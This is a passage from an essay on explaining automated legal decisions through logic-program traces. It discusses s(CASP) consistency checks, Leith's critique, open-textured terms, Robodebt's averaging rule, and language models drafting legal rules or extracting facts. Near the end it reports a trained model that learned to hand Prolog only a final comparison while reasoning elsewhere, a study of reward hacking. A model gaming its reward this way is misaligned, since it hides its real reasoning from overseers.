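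A stable ground can fail the but-for test. If a trader were subject to two separate bans, each of them stable, lifting one would still leave the trader banned. Stability means that adding new facts won't overturn a conclusion, while the contrastive method is used to find a change that would reverse it. A claimant might want both.

### Answers from contradictory rules

*XAI-LAW* raises a different objection to s(CASP): it may return an answer even when the program has no stable model. In answer set programming, such a program is inconsistent and supports no conclusions. If the objection were right, s(CASP) could print an orderly derivation of something that does not follow from the program as a whole.

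The worry arises because a system that reasons backwards visits only the rules that bear on the query. Suppose a town's program mistakenly includes a rule that a fishing permit is valid if it is not valid. If the permit is not valid, the rule makes it valid, and if it is valid, nothing supports that conclusion. No consistent set of conclusions exists, so the program has no stable model. But a system answering a query about Nadia's rent allowance would never visit the faulty rule.

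The designers of these systems anticipated the problem and added consistency checks, and the objection fails against a system that runs every check. Marple and Gupta (2014), in *Dynamic Consistency Checking in Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming*, describe how their system Galliwasp finds every rule in which a conclusion depends on its own failure and writes a check for each. For a rule of the form "p if B and not p", the check requires that either B fails or another rule establishes p. The system appends all the checks to every query. *Constraint Answer Set Programming without Grounding* (2018), the original paper on s(CASP), describes the same step. Arias and colleagues give a three-rule program that ends with "r if not r" and state that s(CASP) reports no stable models for it, whatever the query.

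Finding the rules that need a check is harder when they contain variables. According to *Towards Dynamic Consistency Checking in Goal-directed Predicate Answer Set Programming* (2021), s(CASP) then over-approximates, so it also writes checks for some harmless rules. This takes extra time but lets no contradiction through. In *An Approach to the Abstract Interpretation of Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2026), Jurjo-Rivas, Gupta and colleagues present an analysis that recognises some of these harmless rules before the program runs.

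The reply does not cover every version, because some skip checks to save time. A program that places 20 queens on a board so that none attacks another can need 25,100 checks. Marple and Gupta therefore introduced a mode that runs only the checks connected with the query. When they joined three puzzles into one program and asked about one of them, the query took 9.8 seconds with all the checks and 0.09 seconds in the new mode. If the program has a stable model, every answer in this mode still belongs to one. If it has none, the mode can still return an answer, as Marple and Gupta intended. According to its source code, SWI-Prolog's version of s(CASP) similarly collects only the constraints that overlap with the rules behind the query, so the objection is correct for that version.

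This behaviour has some merit in law, because a large body of legislation probably contains a contradiction somewhere, and a mistake about fishing permits should not stop every claim for a rent allowance. Nadia's trace would still faithfully report her derivation. But she couldn't tell from it whether the rest of the program was consistent, so the town should run the full check whenever it changes the rules. The check should include facts from some past cases, because some contradictions appear only when particular facts trigger two conflicting rules at once.

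Even the full check detects only conflicts that the program encodes. If one rule concludes that a permit is valid and another concludes that it is void, s(CASP) will derive both unless the program states that the two exclude each other. If the programmer writes the second conclusion as the explicit negation of the first, s(CASP) adds the necessary constraint automatically. Otherwise somebody has to notice the conflict and write the constraint by hand.

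## Does the trace give the law's reasons or the programmer's reading of the law?

A program can pass every consistency check and still contain a rule that no legislature enacted. A derivation is valid only relative to the program's rules, so it can't show whether those rules state the law.

The case of Rose, the foundling from Leeds, shows how a programmer's choice can look like law. Section 1(2) treats an abandoned newborn as meeting the conditions of section 1(1), and Sergot and colleagues assumed that people acquire citizenship under section 1(1) at birth. Rose would therefore have become a citizen on the day she was born. But that date may be unknown, so the programmers used the day she was found, which they call a reasonable approximation that would be easy to change. Rose's trace would show that she acquired citizenship on that day under section 1(2), and a reader would naturally assume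 that the date, like the section number, came from the Act.

Other choices took more work. One provision covers people who became citizens by descent "or would have done so but for his having died". Read literally, this requires someone to imagine how else the world would have differed if the person had lived. The team decided that the drafters had meant something narrower and had used the phrase as shorthand for a complicated set of conditions. They worked out those conditions from the rest of the Act and wrote extra rules for people who had died too early but otherwise qualified. They report that the main difficulty was discovering what the drafter had intended. A trace would print these reconstructed conditions in the same way as it prints a place of birth.

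Sergot and colleagues compare their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. Mathematicians can prove theorems from axioms, but there is "no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". The team saw no alternative to trial and error, at least for legislation that already exists.

### Leith's attack

Philip Leith objected to the whole approach, not just to a few debatable choices. In *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986), he accused the Imperial College team of having a muddled view of the legal process. He argued that the clear legal rule is a fiction, because the sources of law support different interpretations and have unwritten exceptions, and judges can bend them. He concluded that anyone who turns a statute into "if" rules misunderstands what legal rules are and how courts use them. The dispute reached *The Guardian* in 1987, and Kowalski wrote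 an article in reply.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) returned to the argument with evidence from interviews with barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the legal rules. One, who worked on licensing disputes, said that the authorities had defined every word of the statute and that the parties, with money at stake, would contest every tiny point. Another said that the success of almost every case depended on the judge. Leith concluded that law develops through confrontation between rival readings, whereas an encoding is static, and found it ludicrous to imagine two litigants waving printouts at a judge, each showing that its owner should win.

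Defenders of logic programming replied that the 1986 paper set out only to apply written rules mechanically. In *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990), Kowalski and Sergot say that a simple system with a single, fixed interpretation can help with the routine administration of complex law. For advising citizens or testing proposed legislation, they think it better to build a system that holds several interpretations, which may conflict. In *Hierarchical formalizations* (1991), Routen and Bench-Capon add that they know of nobody who believes deduction from encoded rules is a complete model of legal reasoning. They want a program to give users the logical consequences of the legislation and let them decide what to do with those consequences.

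This reply answers part of Leith's evidence well. Barristers see the disputes that reach court, while a benefits office decides thousands of claims that no lawyer looks at, and many of those depend on a date or an amount. But disputes are also a safeguard. If nobody argues for another reading of the law, the program's reading becomes the law in practice for everyone it affects.

The two printouts might also be more useful than Leith allows. The judge could compare them and find the first step at which they differ, which would often be the real issue. The judge would then need reasons that neither printout contains to decide it. Rotolo and Sartor hold that when a provision has two possible interpretations, an explanation must include the reasons for choosing one over the other.

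Leith also objects to the logic itself. Logicians often read one of their connectives as "if ... then", and Leith cites the philosopher Susan Haack, who quotes P. F. Strawson's view that this reading is definitely wrong. This objection is less damaging, because a logic program doesn't depend on capturing everything that "if" means in English. Bench-Capon (1994), in *Legal Theory and Legal KBS* (knowledge-based systems), describes a rule in such a program as only a licence to infer a conclusion. For example, the rule that someone is a bachelor if he is male and unmarried is an instruction to the computer and doesn't put any unmarried man under an obligation to be a bachelor.

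### The ambiguity that encoding brings out

Some supporters use Leith's point about rival readings as an argument for encoding. Layman Allen, an American lawyer, proposed in 1957 that people rewrite legislation in symbolic logic to find its ambiguities. Routen and Bench-Capon explain that Allen worried about small words such as "unless", and about provisions with "if" that might mean "if and only if". Anyone who encodes a statute has to pick a meaning for such words, which a reader can pass over.

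Sergot and colleagues agreed, although they found the British Nationality Act less imprecise than they had expected and could usually identify the intended reading easily. In January 1984 they demonstrated the program to Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act, and the officials saw that it could be useful for drafting.

Whoever encodes the law gets the benefit. As with the American tax rule on home sales, the trace doesn't show that another reading was possible.

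Morris (2020) argues in a thesis on automated legal services that an encoding should be treated as one interpretation of the law, and that this answers many of the criticisms. This is a sensible concession, and it means that a trace should be presented as reasoning from that interpretation. A refusal should then begin "on the department's reading of section 12" and, where the department knows of another reading, give the reason for its own. Programmers could make the choice of interpretation a condition of the rule, so that it appears in the trace as a step the claimant can dispute.

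### Who decides that someone has a good character?

Some legal terms are hard to encode because the law deliberately leaves their limits open. The British Nationality Act requires applicants for naturalisation to be of good character but doesn't define the phrase. Legal philosophers call this open texture, meaning that the term clearly covers some cases and clearly excludes others, but its wording doesn't settle the cases in between.

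A logic program needs a definite answer before it can continue. It gets one from a person. Suppose Elena applies for naturalisation and meets every other requirement, but she has a ten-year-old conviction for shoplifting. A caseworker decides that this counts against her and doesn't confirm her good character. The trace might read:

```
Elena does not qualify for naturalisation, because
    there is no evidence that Elena is of good character.
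```

Elena needs to know whether the conviction was the reason, whether the caseworker considered how old it was, and what standard applied. The caseworker made that judgment before the program received its input. The derivation stops at this contested judgment, so the program can't explain what decided the case, although it can explain the undisputed steps in detail.

Drafters often want such a gap. Bench-Capon, who had worked for the Department of Health and Social Security, describes how its staff combined rigid conditions, such as an age limit, with loose ones that left adjudicators room to reach a just decision. One benefit was for married women whose ill health made them incapable of paid work and of "a substantial amount of their normal household duties". The department used "substantial" to avoid defining household duties. Adjudicators differed greatly in whom they accepted. A tribunal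 eventually gave a definitive interpretation, but it was more generous than the policy-makers had intended, so they had the legislation amended.

Before that ruling, two women with the same illness could have received opposite decisions with equally correct derivations, which would have differed only in whether one condition was answered yes or no. Each woman could at least have used the trace to see which condition to argue about. But somebody would have had to compare many cases to discover that adjudicators were applying different standards.

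Bench-Capon goes further and argues that even apparently plain conditions need a decision. To make this visible, he writes the rules for an imaginary benefit roughly like this:

```
the claimant receives the benefit
    if the judge holds that the claimant is over 65
    and the judge holds that the claimant lives in the UK
    and the claimant seems deserving to the judge
```

Residence is a technical term in law, so whether a claimant "lives in the UK" is open to argument, even though it sounds like a question of fact. A judge determined to help a claimant of 55 might even hold that poor health and a hard life should count as ten more years, though Bench-Capon admits that this would be an extreme interpretation. On his view, every yes to the program's questions is a separate legal decision. A judge who answers them is deciding the case, while a claimant's adviser is predicting what the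 judge will decide.

Bench-Capon thinks the words "the judge holds that" can usually be left out of the code as long as trained users keep them in mind. Someone who receives a printed refusal has not had that training, so an explanation for claimants should name the person or office behind each answer. For a term such as "good character", it should also give that person's reasons in their own words.

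Programmers can also try to move the judgment further down the tree by writing more rules. If judges had found every widow who ever applied to be deserving, a programmer could add a rule that widows are deserving. The trace would gain another level, but an ordinary trace would not show that the new rule has a different standing from the age limit. Parliament enacted the age limit, while the rule about widows only generalises from past cases, and the next judge is free to ignore it.

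### Rules without their reasons

Builders of medical programs had met a similar problem in the 1970s. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, advised on which antibiotics to use for serious infections. It worked backwards through several hundred rules and could answer "why" and "how" questions much as APES later did. William Clancey recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that, within a few months of joining the project in 1975, he wrote an essay on why one of its simplest rules was so hard to understand. The rule told doctors not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to young children.

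MYCIN could report that it had rejected tetracycline because the patient was five years old, but it could not explain why age mattered. Tetracycline binds to calcium in growing teeth and bones and can permanently discolour the teeth. The physicians who supplied the rule knew this but left it out because the program gave the same advice without it. *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey 1981, published as a journal article in 1983) distinguishes several kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules left implicit. These include the support for a rule, such as the facts about teeth, and strategy, such as the reason for asking one question before another.

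The missing support matters most in an unusual case. A doctor has to know that the rule exists to prevent stained teeth to be able to tell when to break it, for example when a child might otherwise die and no other drug will work.

If Nadia's town requires twelve months' residence to discourage people from moving there for the allowance, an official can't waive the condition merely because she moved for a job. The purpose matters when the wording is open to interpretation. If Nadia had lived in the town for years but spent three months last winter with her sick mother, it would be debatable whether those months broke her residence. The purpose of the condition would give her a good argument that they didn't, but she wouldn't find that argument in a trace that contains only the rule.

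William Swartout tried to supply the missing reasons with XPLAIN, a program he described in 1983. He used it to build a system that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. Programmers gave XPLAIN a model of medical facts, such as what raised calcium does to the heart, and a set of general principles, such as reducing the dose when something makes the patient more sensitive to the drug. XPLAIN combined the two to generate the advice program and recorded how it had done so. When a doctor asked why the program needed the level of calcium in the blood, XPLAIN could use this record to explain that calcium and digitalis both make the heart more excitable and together could cause a fatal disturbance of its rhythm.

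A legal version would need a model of each provision's purpose, and lawyers disagree about purposes at least as much as about words. Researchers can test whether calcium affects the heart, but the evidence for a statute's purpose might be a minister's speech and a compromise between two parties who wanted different things.

In the 1970s the MYCIN team thought of such reasons as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993 Clancey instead called them design rationales, written after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove that it is right. Similarly, if a department added a purpose to each rule in its program, readers would learn what the department believed the rule was for, but not whether the rule is correct.

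### Showing what stands behind each step

Bench-Capon's remedy is to print the authority for each rule. He argues that a plain proof trace is not enough because users must know where a rule comes from before they can decide whether to accept it. He, Coenen and Orton had already applied this idea to the British Nationality Act program in 1993. They took their layout from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided everyday arguments into parts. The claim is what someone wants to establish, and the data are the facts offered for it. The warrant is the general rule that leads from data to claim, and the backing is what gives the rule its authority.

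For Peter's citizenship, a table on these lines could look like this:

| Claim | Warrant | Backing |
|---|---|---|
| Peter acquired British citizenship | A child born in the UK to a qualifying parent is a citizen | Section 1(1) of the Act |
| He acquired it on the day of his birth | Citizenship under section 1(1) begins at birth | The programmers' assumption |
| William is Peter's parent | A father is a parent | Common knowledge |
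| William had the right of abode | None, because the user entered this | The user's reading of the Immigration Act 1971 |

Peter's original tree shows all four claims in the same typeface, joined by the same lines, although only the first rests directly on the words of section 1(1). A lawyer for the Home Office can use the table to see where to start, and programmers could produce it with little effort, since they only have to store a source beside each rule.

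Bench-Capon accepts that critics of rule-based systems may have had a fair case against the original British program, which he thinks represents a rather extreme view. He believes that later systems escape the criticism if their users understand how those systems relate to the rules. That is a lot to expect of members of the public who receive an explanation. A backing can also be wrong, since a programmer may cite a section that doesn't support the rule, and no program of this kind will detect the mistake.

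### Robodebt: correct arithmetic and an unlawful debt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to demand that more than 400,000 people repay about 1.7 billion Australian dollars in welfare payments. The scheme was conventional software, but its central rule is easy to write as a logic program, and the result shows that a decision can follow correctly from a program's rules and still be unlawful.

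The scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures didn't match, the agency asked the person to explain. When people didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the software often divided the annual figure evenly across the period of employment on record, which could be a whole year of 26 fortnights.

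Suppose Mia earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. She claimed a benefit only while she was out of work, and truthfully reported no income. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. Mia was entitled to $600 in each fortnight without work and received exactly that, so she owes nothing.

Her employer reported $26,000 for the year. The averaging rule could be written like this:

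```
the income of X in fortnight F is A / 26
    if X's employer reported income A for the year
    and not [X has supplied payslips for the year]
```

A logic program with this rule would print:

```
Mia owes $6,500, because
    Mia received $600 in each of 13 fortnights, and
    Mia was entitled to $100 in each of them, because
        Mia's income in each of them was $1,000, because
            Mia's employer reported $26,000 for the year, and
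            there is no evidence that Mia supplied payslips, and
            26,000 / 26 = 1,000, and
        half of 1,000 is 500, and
        600 - 500 = 100, and
    13 x (600 - 100) = 6,500.
```

Every calculation is correct. The employer did report $26,000, and Mia did not supply payslips. The derivation is valid and would accurately show what the program did. But Mia owes nothing, and the program gets this wrong because its rule treats an average as what she earned in a particular fortnight.

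The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, explained why this was unlawful. Social security law based these payments on the income a person earned or received in each fortnight. Dividing an annual total by 26 establishes that income only if the person's earnings never changed. Without better evidence, the agency had no proper basis for concluding that a debt existed, and requiring the recipient to disprove the debt did not provide one. In earlier years, staff had commonly asked employers for the records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to get them, sometimes for jobs they had left years before.

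Suppose Noah earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the same year. He claimed the benefit for 13 of those fortnights, hid his earnings, and was overpaid by $6,500. If he didn't reply either, his trace would be identical to Mia's apart from the name, because the program had no information that could show she had been honest and he had not.

### What a trace would have exposed

Many recipients did not know how the agency had calculated its figure. The full trace would have shown Mia that the program assigned her $1,000 in fortnights when she had no job. She could have seen that this was false without knowing any law. The line about payslips would have shown her that the claim depended partly on her silence, and which documents could defeat it.

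A lawyer would have asked which section authorised the division by 26. In a table like Peter's, the agency could have cited the Act's payment rates and income test as backing for the other steps. For this averaging step, it would have had to leave the backing blank or cite its own practice.

These advantages depend on somebody printing the right lines. A shortened trace could state that Mia's income was $1,000 a fortnight "according to tax office data", which makes an average sound like a measurement. The department responsible for welfare policy would also not have learned anything from better traces that its lawyers didn't already know. The Royal Commission found that they had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind might not be consistent with the legislation. The scheme went ahead anyway. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that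 a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato based on averaged income was not valid. Traces would mainly have helped people outside the government, who might have brought such a case earlier.

People who encoded benefits law in the 1980s knew that a department's practice could differ from the law. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law* describes work that Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues began in 1986 on Supplementary Benefit, whose legislation filled some 600 pages. The clerks who decided claims had no formal legal training and relied on an official handbook of similar size. Different people amended the handbook and the legislation, so the two could differ. Another team in the same project was building a system for the clerks, starting from the handbook. A trace from such a system shows the department's guidance, even if each line looks like a legal rule.

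### Checking an encoding against the law

The most basic check is to compare the program with the statute section by section, which is possible only if the programmer has kept the statute's structure. Routen and Bench-Capon illustrate this with a British pension for people who had passed pensionable age by 5 July 1948. A separate section defined pensionable age as 65 for men and 60 for women. If a programmer had asked an expert in August 1978 who qualified, the answer might have been "men over 95 and women over 90". That answer would have become wrong within a year, because a man who turned 95 in early 1979 had been only 64 on 5 July 1948. A program built on it would have granted pensions to such men and printed their age as the reason.

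A programmer who encodes the two sections separately avoids this. If Parliament changes the definition of pensionable age, somebody edits one rule, and every other rule that uses the term then uses the new definition. A checker can also compare each section with its rule without reconstructing a calculation that combines several sections.

Exceptions make it harder to match each rule to one passage of the law. Section 79(1) of the Housing Act 1985 defines a secure tenancy, and section 79(2) makes that definition subject to exceptions in a schedule and several other sections. The programmer can fold all of them into one long rule, which may be logically correct but matches no single passage of the Act. Alternatively, the rule can end with a condition such as "and no exception in Schedule 1 applies". Some researchers disliked this second approach because they wanted to model the law and not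 the layout of the document. But the layout is useful in an explanation, because tenants who read that condition know where in the Act to look. Routen and Bench-Capon preferred to encode section 79(2) as a statement about other rules, much as Morris later did for Singapore's lawyers. They accepted that the result would no longer be a simple logic program.

Checking that each rule corresponds closely to the legislation would have caught the averaging rule, which corresponds to nothing in it, but would not catch a rule that follows the words of a section and misses how the courts have interpreted them. Somebody who knows the case law has to read the encoding to find that kind of error.

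Like Sadri, the Supplementary Benefit team worked without lawyers in this early period, which was acceptable because they were doing research. Bench-Capon and colleagues state that accuracy becomes critical once people use the program in practice. They considered first writing out their interpretation in structured English so that others could check it before anyone coded it, but decided that this would duplicate the work because their code was already so close to English. A lawyer asked to approve several hundred rules might still have wanted the English version.

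Running the program on cases with known answers and investigating every mismatch can reveal errors that both programmer and lawyer missed. The right answers can be hard to establish, however. If the programmers supply them, the answers will contain the same misreadings as the program. Decided court cases are a better source, but none exist for a new statute. Sergot and colleagues ran only a limited number of tests, mostly on the citizenship of real and invented people, because they never intended to build a working system.

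The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. The averaging rule would give the correct result for a thousand people with steady wages, but Mia's case would immediately reveal the error. A tester therefore has to look for facts that vary but that the rule treats as constant, and has to add new cases after a ruling like the one on household duties.

Some governments are trying to do the checking earlier. They are experimenting with drafting rules in machine-readable form alongside the ordinary text, an approach called Rules as Code, although COHUBICOL finds no settled consensus on what the term covers. Drafters who wrote both versions together could decide themselves when a foundling becomes a citizen, and put the answer in the Act. A court could still read the text differently from the drafters, unless the legislature also gave the code legal force.

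Bench-Capon and colleagues also noted, but did not pursue, the possibility of checking the legislation and the clerks' handbook for consistency, since both were supposed to describe the same entitlements. A department could encode both, run the two programs on the same claims, and have a lawyer examine every case in which the results differ. An encoding of Robodebt's practice would give Mia a debt of $6,500, while an encoding of the legislation would give her none.

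## What does a trace show when a language model writes the rules or the facts?

Encoding law by hand is slow. In 1983 Sadri spent two months encoding part of a single Act, and a department that wanted to compare its handbook with its legislation would have to encode both. Someone also has to turn each claimant's letters, leases and payslips into facts the program can use. Researchers now give much of this work to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write code as well as prose. Researchers call the translation of ordinary language into formal rules or facts autoformalization.

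How much of a trace a reader can rely on depends on what the language model does. A department could have a model draft the rules once and have people review them before use. It could keep hand-written rules and have a model extract the facts of each case from the documents. Or it could give a model both the rules and the facts and have it report the conclusion without a Prolog engine or other solver.

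| What the model does | What the trace still guarantees | What people have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the rules | The conclusion follows from the drafted rules and the facts | Whether each rule states the law |
| Extracts the facts | The conclusion follows from the rules and the extracted facts | Whether each fact is true of this person |
| Reports the reasoning itself | Nothing | Every step |

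An error in a drafted rule affects everyone the rule covers, but one good review can remove it. A review of the program won't find errors in extracted facts, because those differ from person to person.

### Rules that a model drafted

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025, translate twenty rules from German court decisions about the solid white line on roads into Prolog. They tested three prompts. The first contained the rule in its ordinary wording and 19 worked examples. The second did the same with sentences close to Logical English. The third had no examples and instructed the model to identify who must or may do what, then describe the road scene with everything the rule takes for granted, then write the Prolog, and finally explain it briefly. Human reviewers accepted 12 translations from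 the ordinary wording, 11 from the near-Logical English and 15 from the staged prompt.

With only twenty rules, these differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence. The errors are more informative. One rule concerns two lanes separated by a solid white line, each for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. It bans a driver in the left lane from crossing the line into the right lane. Given the rule in its ordinary wording, GPT-4.1 wrote "and" instead of "or", so the ban covered only lanes meant for both kinds of traffic. If both lanes were only for traffic going straight ahead, the program would find no ban. A trace of that result would show no evidence that the driver must stay in lane, and every step behind it would be valid.

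For vague terms such as "safe distance", GPT-4.1 often created a condition with that name but did not define it. A person then has to decide whether the condition is met, as with "good character".

The study appeared in September 2026, when GPT-4.1 was already an old model, so the result of 15 out of 20 is a poor guide to what current models can do. A newer model may confuse "and" with "or" less often, but Prolog will still run a rule containing that mistake without an error message, whoever wrote it.

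Some errors are harder to see because the rule is well formed and sensible. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had a model invent a short data-protection case with a yes-or-no question, draft the rule that answers it, and list the facts. An ordinary program then applied the rule to the facts. The drafts were good when a provision depended on explicit conditions, but worse for absolute rights, narrow exceptions, violations by omission, and the difference between having a right and following the procedure for using it. Most of these errors came from how the model summarised the provision, while the logic was usually sound.

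This could happen with Article 21 of the GDPR, which lets people object to the use of their data for direct marketing and requires the company to stop if they do. For certain other uses, the same article lets an organisation continue if it has compelling legitimate grounds. Suppose a model applies that exception to marketing too. The trace would show that the company may keep sending advertisements because it has compelling grounds, and it would correctly cite Article 21 for both the right and the exception. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to know or look up which paragraph the exception belongs to.

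Nguyen and colleagues used four more model-based agents to score each draft from 0 to 100. One judged the invented case, another the form of the rule, another the logic and another the law. Drafts that averaged above 70 went on to human reviewers. Averaging is a weak safeguard here, because a draft that scored 20 on the law and 95 on everything else would still pass with an average of about 76. The human reviewers would then have to catch the problem, and the three high scores might make them less suspicious.

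A statute can also leave the model a choice of readings. Section 121 of the US tax code, the exemption for gains on the sale of a home, has another ambiguity besides the one the Logical English team found. A couple filing jointly can exempt up to $500,000 if they meet the conditions. Otherwise, they can exempt the sum of what each spouse could exempt alone, at most $250,000 each. People who have to sell early, for instance because of a new job, get a reduced exemption based on whichever limit "is applicable", but the section does not settle which limit that is.

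*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) uses an example that the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already identified. A husband has lived in his house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and a year later they sell because her job has moved. On one reading of the statute, they can exempt $500,000. On the other, the husband gets his full $250,000 and the wife gets half of hers, because she has lived there for one of the required two years, for a total of $375,000. The researchers asked GPT-4o about the statute in three ways, and it found the conflict in one of them. They then used GPT-4o and GPT-5 to help write a Prolog program containing both readings, and the program reported the conflict every time.

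The team already knew about the conflict, so the example shows that a program can display two readings once somebody has thought of both, but not that the method would find unknown conflicts. It is still a useful warning about drafted rules. Tax regulations have since settled on the smaller amount, but a model given only the statute could reasonably choose $500,000. The trace would then cite the correct section number with an amount that the tax authority would reject.

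### A valid trace with a false fact

Suppose the French town from Nadia's case keeps its hand-written rules for the rent allowance but has a language model read the applicants' documents. Karim has lived there since 2021. His file contains a lease renewed on 1 February 2026, and the model takes that as the date he moved there. He applies on 1 October, and the program refuses him because eight months is less than the required twelve. His incorrect trace differs from Nadia's correct one only in the name.

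Such errors add up quickly. Suppose a decision needs eight extracted facts, the model gets each one right 98% of the time, and errors in different facts are independent. The chance that all eight are right is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. Out of 10,000 claims, nearly 1,500 would contain at least one false fact, and the derivation would still be valid in every one. For all eight facts to be right in 99% of claims, the model would have to get each fact right about 99.87% of the time.

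Real errors are often not independent. If the model reads the wrong person's lease, several facts will be wrong at once. With each fact still 98% accurate, the share of claims with no errors can range from 84%, if no two errors fall in the same claim, to 98%, if they all fall in the same few claims. Independence is therefore close to the worst case. Some false facts also don't change the outcome. If the model had read 2022 instead of 2021 as the year Karim arrived, he would still have received the allowance.

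Karim can at least see the wrong date in his trace. A fact that the model missed is harder to notice, because negation as failure treats whatever the program can't prove as false, and the trace then lists that as a reason. If Mia had sent her payslips and the model had overlooked the attachment, the program would have averaged her income because there was "no evidence" that she had supplied them. That line would match the facts the program had received but not her file. People who receive money because of a false fact also have little reason to study the trace.

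### Tests on American tax law

Researchers have measured these errors with a set of tax problems called SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment. It contains 376 invented cases and nine sections of the American tax code, edited to be unambiguous and self-contained. People translated the sections and cases into Prolog by hand, so the right answers are known. The answer is yes or no in 276 cases and the amount of tax owed in the other 100.

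*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026; first posted August 2025) tested models on those 100 cases in three ways. In the first, each model calculated the tax itself from the text of the statute. In the second, it wrote a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts. In the third, it received the hand-written rules and five similar cases that people had already translated, and wrote only the facts. A case counted as unanswered if the program failed to run properly within ten seconds, and an answer counted as right only if it matched the correct tax to the dollar. The table gives the right, wrong and unanswered cases for four of the models.

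| Model | Calculates the tax itself | Writes rules and facts | Writes only the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |

Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did best when people had written the rules. Part of the gain may come from the five similar cases, which show the model how to phrase its facts. GPT-5 answered correctly less often when it wrote the rules as well as the facts than when it calculated the tax itself. It also gave fewer wrong answers, because many of its programs failed to run.

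Jurayj and colleagues argue that a logic program lets taxpayers and auditors inspect how the system actually reached its answer. This is true of wrong answers too. For GPT-5's nine wrong answers in the last column, people had written the rules and Prolog had done the arithmetic, so the errors were almost certainly in the facts GPT-5 wrote. An auditor who checked only whether each line followed from the ones beneath it would have approved all nine.

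The traces would not show how serious the errors were either. The paper estimates their cost by adding the full amount of any overpayment, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270 for each unanswered case, which is what filing costs the average American. With hand-written rules, errors and unanswered cases cost an average of $15.78 per case for GPT-5 and $247.99 for GPT-4.1, though the two models made almost the same number of errors. Without the charge for unanswered cases, the cost is about $25 per error for GPT-5 and over $2,900 for GPT-4.1. A few large errors can account for most of such an average, so the figure for GPT-4.1 is very uncertain.

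Anyone can download SARA, so a model may have seen the cases and answers during training. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, May 2026) tested for this contamination with a quiz in which a model had to pick the original wording of a SARA case from a set that also included slightly altered versions. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90.5% and the older GPT-4o at least 24.5%. A model might also prefer the original because the altered versions read less naturally, but the scores suggest that the newer models had seen much of SARA.

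The team then changed the numbers in the rules, the cases or both, and recalculated the answers with the hand-written Prolog. On yes-or-no questions that involve arithmetic, GPT-5's accuracy without Prolog fell from 98% to 73% when both the rules and the cases had changed. When GPT-5 wrote only the facts and Prolog applied the rules, accuracy stayed at 95%. The fall could be because GPT-5 had memorised the original answers. The new questions may also be harder, since the false amounts in them differ from the correct tax by only 1% to 5%.

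Prolog had an advantage in this comparison. When only the rules change, a model that extracts facts has the same job as before, and the engine applies the same rules that produced the answer key. Surprisingly, some Prolog results still got worse. With o4-mini extracting the facts, the share of tax amounts that were exactly right fell from 85% to 69%. Perhaps some wrongly extracted facts didn't affect the tax under the old thresholds but did under the new ones. If so, a department that tests its fact extraction under this year's rules can't assume that the error rate in tax amounts will stay the same after the next budget.

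The models also did worse with Prolog than alone on yes-or-no questions without arithmetic, such as whether somebody counts as a dependant. GPT-5 got 90% of these right by itself and 81% through Prolog. When a rule is simple, Prolog helps little, and translating the rule adds a chance of error.

These results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models should extract facts more accurately. But the SARA cases are short and, unlike real tax files, contain no contradictory documents, missing pages or disputed events.

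### Programs that leave out the reasoning

When a model writes a whole program for each case, it can also put very little in it. Nadia's refusal could come from this program:

```
refused(nadia) :- 8 < 12.
```

The trace would read "Nadia is refused, because 8 is less than 12". This is faithful to the program, but it doesn't show that 8 is the number of months she has lived in the town or that 12 is the required minimum. The model worked those out beforehand, either in prose or in no visible form, and gave Prolog only the final comparison.

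*Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2025) describes a small model trained on school arithmetic problems and rewarded mainly when its Prolog program gave the right answer. The training unintentionally produced a model that reasoned in prose and used Prolog only for the last calculation. This was the most accurate version, and it solved about 90% of the test problems, but fewer than 2% of its programs met a basic standard of structure, which required at least one definition of the program's own and one arithmetic constraint. When the instructions required the model to declare every number as a named fact, 95% of the programs met the standard, but only 67% of the answers were right.

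The model had 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and a larger one might manage both. But whatever the model's size, if training rewards only correct answers, a one-line program that gives the right answer gets the same reward as a complete one. Hand-written rules largely prevent this problem, because the model may then supply only certain kinds of facts, such as dates and amounts, and the rules must derive the conclusion. A department that lets a model write whole programs should at least check that each program contains the statute's conditions.

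### Conclusions that no solver reached

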